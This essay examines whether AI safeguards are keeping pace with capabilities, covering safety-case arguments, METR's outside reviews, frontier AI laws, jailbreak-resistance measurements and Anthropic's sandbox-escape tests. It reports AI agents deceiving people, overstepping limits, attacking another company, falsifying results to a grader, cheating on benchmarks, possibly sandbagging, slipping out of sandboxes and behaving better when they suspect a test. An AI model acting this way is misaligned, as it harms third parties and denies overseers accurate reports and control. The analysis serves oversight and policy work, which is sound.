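Anthropic has also practised writing cases about misalignment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that this conclusion also applied to future models within a specified scope. The company needs a new case for any model outside that scope.

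### Inability, safeguards and trust

For a few years, companies mostly argued that their models were safe because the models lacked dangerous abilities, as Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described early in 2025. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies two premises behind such arguments. One is that a model that doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't use it to cause harm. The other is that evaluators will see weaker warning signs before a dangerous ability appears.

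A model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks an ability, because the testers may not have drawn out its full performance. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% in several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish only a lower limit on a model's abilities. If skilled testers fail after months of trying, a hidden ability becomes less likely, but nobody can say by how much. The model might also be underperforming on purpose.

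A warning sign helps only if a test catches it before the dangerous ability arrives. Suppose the dangerous ability follows the warning sign by four months, and the company tests its models every three months. A test will then catch the warning sign in time. If progress becomes twice as fast, the gap shrinks to two months, and a third of the time the dangerous ability will arrive before the next test. The company would have to test twice as often to keep its old margin.

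A safeguards argument starts from the premise that the model could do harm, and is meant to show that filters, monitors or limited access would prevent that harm. To test this, researchers run control evaluations, in which people play the part of a model that is trying to defeat the safeguards. Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research develops these tests, compared them to bank security. A bank expects some of its tellers to be dishonest, so it makes stealing hard for all of them.

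A company can also argue that a model is trustworthy, meaning that it wouldn't do harm even if it could and nothing stopped it. This is the hardest argument to support. Honeypot tests can expose a badly behaved model but can't prove that a model is well behaved, especially if it recognises the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Trustworthiness also doesn't protect against someone stealing the weights and retraining the model.

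An inability argument depends on the model lacking a capability, so it fails once the model gains that capability. Arguments based on safeguards or trust can still hold as capability rises, but they become harder to support because a more capable model may be better at evading monitors and recognising tests.

### From "cannot" to "cannot rule out"

Shlegeris told Transformer that inability arguments would fail "over the next year". In biology and cybersecurity, the companies' own findings largely bear him out.

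| Date | Model | Developer's finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | "On the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats | Treated as below the High threshold |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Below Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons | No stronger safeguards required |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Might have dangerous biological abilities | Stronger safeguards |
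| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | No definitive proof of High cyber ability | Treated as High, with some abilities blocked |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Critical cyber ability can't be ruled out | Release delayed, and some work paused |

In May 2025, Anthropic was still using both arguments, relying on inability for Sonnet 4 and on safeguards for Opus 4. But some of its evidence for inability was no longer valid. For the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had said that one biology benchmark was too saturated to rule out dangerous abilities. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) notes that Anthropic didn't repeat this warning for the Claude 4 models.

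The same thing happened later with AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. By August its models had saturated its best task-based tests, and rud.is found that Anthropic stated its conclusion with noticeably less confidence.

This record is what one would expect if capabilities were outpacing evaluation, since companies could once show that a model was below a threshold and now they often can't. But a careful company with good safeguards would produce the same record, because it would expect its models to become dangerous eventually and add safeguards before it had proof. A company that waited for proof would issue fewer "cannot rule out" findings and be less safe.

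When a company stops arguing that its models are incapable of causing harm and argues instead that its safeguards prevent it, the quality of the new argument is better evidence of whether capabilities are outpacing evaluation and containment than the change itself. If the new argument is about as convincing as the old one was, the company has only changed methods. The public has less assurance than before if the old argument was well tested and the new one barely has been.

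Timing also helps separate the two explanations. OpenAI's finding about Astra came nearly four months before the AI Security Institute's supporting results, which points to useful caution. If outside tests or real attacks began to confirm dangerous abilities before developers suspected them, the gap would be the better explanation.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Most safety cases come from the developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is instead an outside assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

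METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). Each part matches one of the three kinds of safety argument, since a company can argue that its agents are unable to do the harm, trustworthy enough not to try, or prevented from succeeding by safeguards.

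On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish them, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, though, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. On opportunity, monitoring varied in quality but caught many instances of harmful behaviour.

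METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The reassuring half of this conclusion is an inability argument. METR didn't expect that argument to last, because it predicted that agents would become able to sustain much more robust rogue deployments in the following months.

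The attack on Hugging Face in July partly tested METR's conclusion. Hundreds of agents organised without permission, and OpenAI didn't notice for about a week. But OpenAI had started the runs itself, and the attack faded as the runs ended. This fits the view that agents could start unauthorised activity but not sustain it, though it doesn't show whether they were getting better at sustaining it.

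The spring conclusion rested partly on METR's view that monitoring agents' reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models relied on ordinary language for hard tasks. In November, anonymous employees told Axios that the newest internal models wrote down less of their reasoning. If they are right, that support is weaker, and METR would have to reconsider how much opportunity agents have.

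### The exercise from August to October

METR had tentatively planned to repeat the process late in 2026. METR's next exercise was about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, so it doesn't provide a second assessment of the risk of rogue deployments.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study that METR conducted inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees and about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, though its staff wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

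A doubling in the rate of AI progress matters because Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold there. As Cotra explains, the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research.

In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it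 plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it had already met it. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she hadn't seen the unredacted report.

If the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, no available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. The threshold therefore needs a rule for uncertain results, such as acting once the company thinks there is a one in four chance of having crossed it. Without such a rule, a company can report "not yet" until the evidence is overwhelming.

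### Do the results support the conclusions?

Stein-Perlman argued in 2025 that companies mostly failed to explain why their test results showed that their models were safe. OpenAI reported that o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, which was nearly saturated. OpenAI still placed o3 below its threshold without explaining how it decided this or what result would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind drew a similar conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro. It mentioned open-ended testing by experts but shared results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

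He also argued that companies understated what their models could do. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, while METR had scored the same model at 0.51. DeepMind's score on its only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when DeepMind recalculated it to allow several attempts.

These examples show that the companies hadn't justified their conclusions, but the conclusions may still be right. OpenAI may have been right about o3, since a model can beat experts on written questions and still be little help in a laboratory. The trial with 153 participants, which found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models, supports this. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post similarly defended high thresholds because test scores are weak evidence of real usefulness. But a company that relies on this reasoning should state it so that outsiders can check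 it.

In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found a similar weakness in Anthropic's February report on automated research and judged its evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the published evidence, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model more favourably, finding that it generally represented its evidence clearly.

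Anthropic responded to the May criticism by planning changes to the report, which METR assessed in a second review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) addresses the wider complaint by arguing that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to outside evaluators instead of publishing it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that redactions made METR's acceleration findings harder to check, but said the redacted details could show other developers how to go faster.

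This is a reasonable argument for keeping training methods secret, but not for withholding what result would change the company's conclusion, since a pass mark reveals little about how to build a model. A deeper obstacle, according to Cotra, is that companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly verify or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Until there are, an auditor can check whether a company followed its own process but not whether its conclusion is true.

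### The terms of outside review

If the public can't see the evidence, it has to rely on reviewers, who work on very different terms. The October 2026 review in the table is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

| METR exercise | What METR used | What companies could do |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, February to March 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public data | Redact their own information or withdraw silently, but not block the report |
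| Anthropic's misalignment risk, October 2026 | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact or veto the review. Anthropic did neither |
| AI acceleration at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and interviews, but no access to unreleased models | Redact non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Letting companies withdraw silently from a review can distort its results, even if nobody alters the findings. Suppose eight companies join, four of them with serious problems. If three of those four leave, only one in five of the remaining companies has serious problems, compared with half of the original group. Nothing suggests that any company left METR's spring exercise, but under its terms outsiders might not have known.

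Redactions vary in importance. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had left out of its 2025 report on GPT-5, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato said none of it affected the conclusions. The redactions from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) mattered far more. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, so readers at least know where they have to take its word.

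Companies can also narrow a review while it is under way. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR reached any conclusion about it. Confidentiality limits discussion even among reviewers. METR (2026) explains that at its strictest confidentiality level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. This protects the developer's secrets but leaves fewer colleagues to spot a mistake.

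*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it free access and computing credits. METR depends on companies more for access than for money. It admits that its need for good working relationships affected the spring exercise. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and these admissions make them more credible, but reports written on these terms will probably err on the side of politeness.

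Reviewers also have limited time. METR had one month for four companies in the spring, and about eleven weeks for one company in the autumn. A review can be out of date by the time it is published. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models in November, when the company already had newer ones.

### Signs that safety cases are failing

Researchers could track the share of safety claims that rest on a model's inability to cause harm by sorting the claims in every system card by the same rule each year. That share should fall as models improve, whether or not safeguards keep up, so it needs to be read alongside the share of safeguards arguments that still hold after outsiders seriously try to break them. If the first share fell and the second stayed high, developers would be successfully replacing inability arguments with safeguards arguments.

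Another sign is how often companies redefine a threshold just after a model reaches it. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration will be a good test, because the company has said it may soon meet that threshold. A company can have good reasons to change a definition that measured the wrong thing, and it could show good faith by publishing the result under both the old and new definitions.

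Assumptions that later prove false are stronger evidence, because they show that a case was weaker than its readers believed. Examples include the gap in Anthropic's classifiers and the AI Security Institute's outdated judgment that open internet access was an acceptable risk. As with incidents, a rising number of false assumptions could just mean closer checking, so it also helps to record how long each one lasted and whether an audit or an accident exposed it. If false assumptions lasted longer, or accidents exposed a growing share of them, the checks would be falling behind.

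Reviewers' rejections also differ in how serious they are. METR rejected the evidence in Anthropic's February report but accepted its conclusion. It agreed with the August report that the risk was low but questioned whether the models were below the threshold. It would be much worse if reviewers began to reject the conclusions about risk, particularly if the company released the model anyway. A low number of rejections proves little while companies can veto reviews or withdraw from them.

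So far, these signs are stronger evidence that developers are losing the ability to use inability arguments than that safeguards arguments are failing. The evidence that safeguards arguments are failing would be stronger if outsiders repeatedly broke the safeguards that a published case relied on, and each new case took longer to repair than the last. It would be weaker if several generations of models passed such tests under unchanged thresholds, with reviewers free to publish all their findings.

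## What do mandatory controls reveal about the gap?

Companies can withdraw from an outside review, or remove parts of it, because they joined voluntarily. A mandatory control, which is a safety duty set by law or regulation, limits that freedom. By late 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had laws on frontier models.

A new law is weak evidence that safeguards are falling behind. Legislators respond to public alarm, lobbying and elections, so they might pass the same law even if safeguards were keeping up. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois's signed SB 315 on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face announced a breach of its systems. All three laws would exist even if OpenAI's agents had never left their sandbox.

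Politics also shaped what the laws require. California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Eight of the state's members of Congress intervened in the debate over it that year, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). To satisfy opponents of SB 53, lawmakers dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). New York's governor then rewrote her state's bill using the California law as a base, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

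It is more useful to look at what each law covers, what it brings to light and whether anyone enforces it.

### Four laws compared

| Law | In force | Who has duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 days | None | $1 million |
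| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | 72 hours | Yearly, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10^25 operations | "Without undue delay" | No yearly audit, but the European Commission can evaluate models | 3% of yearly sales, or €15 million if that is more |

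New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) uses nearly the same definitions as California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (California Department of Technology). The laws differ more in how quickly they require incidents to be reported, although both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Carahsoft, a technology distributor, lists the same standard and 24-hour deadlines for Illinois as for New York. Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

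The states' fines are small. A $1 million state fine is 0.01% of yearly sales for a developer that sells $10 billion, while the EU could fine the same developer $300 million. A state fine might still hurt through bad publicity, but it would rarely cost as much as delaying a product.

### An attack that nobody had to report

SB 53 had been in force for about half a year when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either.

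The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a single incident involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
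- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the first three don't apply to the Hugging Face attack and that the fourth is doubtful. One obstacle is that the agents' known falsifications targeted an automated grader, not OpenAI's staff.

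The first three categories are lagging indicators, and most near misses fall outside all four. New York's act uses the same categories, so its shorter deadline would have made no difference to this case.

A short reporting deadline also doesn't speed up detection. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. If such a rule had covered the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, OpenAI, which knew by 12 August, would have had to report it by 15 August instead of writing on 10 September. But the 54 days in which OpenAI didn't notice the breach would not have counted as a delay. The report would also have gone to a state office, which may forward it to other government bodies but doesn't have to warn the victim.

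OpenAI has since asked California for a stricter law. It may have learned from the attack, or it may want its competitors to face the same costs. On 18 November the state announced further steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement came about four months after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, which is slightly longer than METR's time horizons now take to double, and passing a law takes much longer than making an announcement.

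### Lines drawn in computing power

The laws in California and New York identify a frontier model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. This figure is convenient because developers know it before testing the model. But compute is only a stand-in for capability, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation.

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes him as adding that in many cases they "used considerably less", and notes a later clarification that the figure includes post-training. Both states count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so if the figure had excluded those stages, the models might still have exceeded the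 threshold.

The revenue test doesn't bring these models back under the law. In New York, a large frontier developer must first be a frontier developer, meaning it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company with $20 billion in revenue and no such model has no duties under the act.

Anthropic has probably trained such a model. One commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models are above the line, and perhaps Opus 5.5 too. If so, Anthropic would still have to publish a safety framework, file a disclosure statement with the state and send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use. But those duties concern frontier models as the act defines them, so Anthropic could release a very capable model below the line without the required safety summaries, and would not have to report a critical incident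 involving it. A yearly audit of compliance with such a law might never examine that model.

For these models, Anthropic can again choose whether to publish system cards. It publishes them anyway, so the public may notice little difference for now.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it still covers any Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. How long the lower threshold remains useful depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would fall below the EU's threshold in about 15 months.

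Growing budgets, by contrast, bring more models above a compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A threshold can therefore cover more models every year and still miss some of the most capable ones. It can also miss computing power used indirectly to build a model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives two examples: distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, and training data written by another model. Regulators often leave both out when they count a model's compute.

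If the strongest models do exceed 10^26 operations, the state laws still cover the models that are probably most dangerous, and the threshold is only partly out of date. The same question affects proposed international agreements to limit AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN thinks Anthropic's figures are bad news for most of these proposals. The commenter replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If a model took 3 × 10^26 operations and new methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26.

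Limits could instead be based on a measurement of the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. However, pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, but it can't make the changes itself. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power, so each update needs a new law.

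### Does the EU's research exemption cover accidents?

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their agents' attacks on other organisations. By early December it was preparing formal investigations of both, which could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

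It isn't clear that the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites lawyers who doubt that the Act covers incidents during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources argued instead that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Article 2 of the Act can be read either way. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that they were testing in a laboratory and the agents got out by accident, while the Commission can answer that agents running code on another company's servers were acting in the real world, whatever the testers intended.

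New York's act has the reverse problem. It explicitly covers internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight, but its threshold for harm is so high that the Hugging Face attack would probably not have met it. The EU may be able to act on less harm, but perhaps not if the harm occurred during research.

Opening an investigation would show little about safeguards, since a regulator might do so simply because the attacks were in the news. The findings could show much more, because the Commission can demand documents. OpenAI invited an outside investigation but excluded the quality of its safeguards from it. If the Commission or a court decides that the exemption applies, Europe's main AI law will not cover the stage of development at which the most serious known failures happened.

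### What officials learn and what the public learns

SB 53's supporters see it partly as a way to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. California responds by letting companies design their own safeguards, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and having public bodies check it. *Trust but Verify* says the state still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

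Much of that information will stay with officials. In New York, large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. These summaries are confidential, and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2028, the public will get a yearly report with anonymized totals. California's yearly reports on incidents and whistleblowers start in 2027 (ZwillGen, 2025).

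The first of these totals could easily mislead, because California could truthfully report no critical safety incidents for 2026 even though hundreds of agents broke into another company that year. Anonymous totals also leave out exposure and don't show which generation of models was involved, so nobody could compare them with the growth of capability.

Federal rules may eventually replace some state duties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois must recognise federal requirements that are at least as strict as its own, including for audits. Federal tests could detect dangers that other tests miss by using classified information about weapons that states and private auditors don't have access to. But secret results can't serve as a public indicator. The government could solve much of this problem by publishing how many models it tested, how many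 it asked developers to change, and how long the changes took, without describing any weapon.

### Legal records worth counting

| Record | Would suggest safeguards are falling behind | Would suggest they are keeping up | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | More per hour of agents' work each year | Fewer, under a definition that includes near misses | A narrow definition keeps the number at zero |
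| Late reports | A growing share, or longer delays | Reports on time, soon after the incident began | The clock starts only at discovery |
| Audits | The same failures after repairs | Passes under strict, published criteria | Developers hire their own auditors |
| Orders to restrict a model | Orders after the model has harmed outsiders | Orders before release, lifted after a repair | A timid regulator issues none |
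| Changes to safety frameworks | Lower standards as models approach them | Higher standards before models reach them | Vague wording hides the direction |
| Outdated rules | Capable models outgrow a definition before it takes effect | Legislators update it first | The rule may have been meant only for the largest models |

New York will require large developers that materially modify their frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so changes will be easier to follow. The state can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less in frameworks that were already vague.

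Audits have a similar weakness. Suppose 95% of developers with good safeguards would pass. If auditors also pass 80% of those with poor safeguards, a pass multiplies the odds that the safeguards are good by only 1.2. If they pass 10% of those with poor safeguards, a pass multiplies the odds by 9.5. Illinois could find out how strict its auditors are by having a second team examine a few developers that passed.

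Several indicators already suggest that laws are falling behind. New York's compute threshold missed many of the year's Claude models before the act took effect. Illinois's audits begin about 18 months after the governor signed the law, and if METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, those horizons will grow about 30-fold over that period. However, a slow law is a problem only if its details depend on a particular level of capability. A duty to report any unauthorised intrusion by an agent would work equally well for weak and strong models, and legislators would not have to update a threshold.

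The best evidence that the gap is narrowing would be serious hazards that a mandatory test or audit caught before release and the developer then fixed. Regulators could publish these as a share of all serious hazards they learned about that year. If the share rose over several generations of models while outside researchers found fewer hazards that the official process had missed, mandatory controls would be catching up with capabilities.

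## What evidence suggests that safeguards are keeping up?

Companies can strengthen their safeguards before a law requires it, and several measurements suggest that some have done so quickly. Part of the evidence concerns the safeguards themselves, such as how long testers need to get past them. The rest concerns how dangerous the models are, because safeguards don't have to improve as fast if models are less useful for causing harm than their test scores imply.

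### Resistance to misuse

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute try to make models answer harmful requests that they should refuse. They call a method that works across a wide range of such requests a universal jailbreak. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes biological misuse tests of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

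A 40-fold rise in six months is a doubling about every five weeks. The institute estimated at the time that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. An attacker's hours and a model's hours aren't on the same scale, but by these figures safeguards were improving much faster than capability.

Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the first was an easy target because its weakness was already public. The testers still got past both systems and every other system they had tested. Once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, other people can copy it in minutes, so the seven hours protect the public only until someone shares the method, unless the company fixes the weakness first.

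Progress was also uneven. Simple, widely available attacks worked on some recent systems, and defences were often much weaker outside biology. In a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance to attack. The institute concluded that resistance depended mostly on how much effort a company put into its defences. This is evidence that safeguards don't have to fall behind as models improve, but it also means that they don't improve without that effort.

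Later evidence comes from a developer and is harder to compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and describes the model's cyber safeguards as about as robust as those of Fable 5.1. These results are encouraging, but they aren't measured in hours, so they can't show whether the 40-fold gain has continued. To find out, the same testers would have to attack each new model with the same budget and publish how long they took.

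### Agents that misuse less of what they find

Filters against misuse don't stop an agent from breaking rules on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. The newest Claude models do much better than earlier ones in tests of this behaviour. Anthropic puts a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and checks whether it uses credentials or files from outside. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

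The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be due to chance. If the models behaved the same way in real work, openings in sandboxes would have to become about 13 times as common to cancel the improvement.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes another Anthropic test, in which models were given routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something just outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they rarely used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. The rate of such misuse fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and to between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.

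Simple measures reduced the problem further. When the instructions named the type of sandbox and listed six rules, models became 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting weaknesses and software that checks actions before they run. With all three measures, models reached outside the sandbox in no more than 3.7% of scenarios.

Removing text that gave a model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, also cut the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Real users may well write such permissive instructions. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, Anthropic cautions against treating the results as real-world risk rates. The company has also not fully established why the newer models improved, though its researchers think that training on respecting boundaries helped.

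A lower rate of misbehaviour doesn't guarantee a lower risk. Anthropic thinks better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing as agents gain capabilities and access (*How we contain Claude across products*, 2026). If failures became 13 times rarer but each did 13 times as much harm, the expected harm would stay the same.

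### Could the models have recognised the tests?

Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested, so part of the fall may only mean that it behaves better when it thinks someone is watching. A simple formula can indicate how large that part might be. Suppose the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and acts on that recognition, and breaks the rules at some underlying rate the rest of the time. Then:

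observed rate = (1 − share of scenarios affected by recognition) × underlying rate

The observed rate for Mythos 5.2 is 3.1%, so each assumption about recognition implies a different underlying rate.

| Assumption | Share affected | Underlying rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition has no effect | 0% | 3.1% |
| Same share as in Anthropic's audit conversations | 43% | 5.4% |
| Same effect as telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark | 79% | 15% |
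| Recognition explains the whole fall from 39% | 92% | 39% |

cheema discusses a figure of 43%, the share of audit conversations in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice. In peralice's experiment, one line about a benchmark cut cheating by 79%, from 34% to 7%, in Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards). If either percentage applied to the sandbox test, at least two thirds of the fall in that test would be real. But neither comes from the sandbox test, and the AI Security Institute's figure for how often Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation is 96%, high enough to explain the whole fall if the model acted on every suspicion.

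Comparing two other models gives a better reason to think that much of the improvement is real. By Anthropic's measure, awareness affected choices about as often in Opus 5.5 (36%) as in Mythos 5.1 (35%). Yet Mythos 5.1 misused outside material in Siren at least about eight times as often as Opus 5.5. Something other than awareness, at least as Anthropic measures it, must account for most of that difference.

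Detected misbehaviour may still fall faster than actual misbehaviour. On peralice's own benchmark of staged temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. Some of the runs the grader flagged looked like false alarms at first, but closer inspection showed that the model had claimed its solutions used slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences changed what the solutions did.

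The fall would be more convincing if it also appeared in runs with real targets. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 21% of the AI Security Institute's runs with live internet access, so its poor sandbox result did reflect a real problem. Developers should not repeat that accident to test Mythos 5.2, but they could compare how often successive models cross boundaries in ordinary internal work, where there are fewer signs that the models are being tested.

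### Novices in a laboratory

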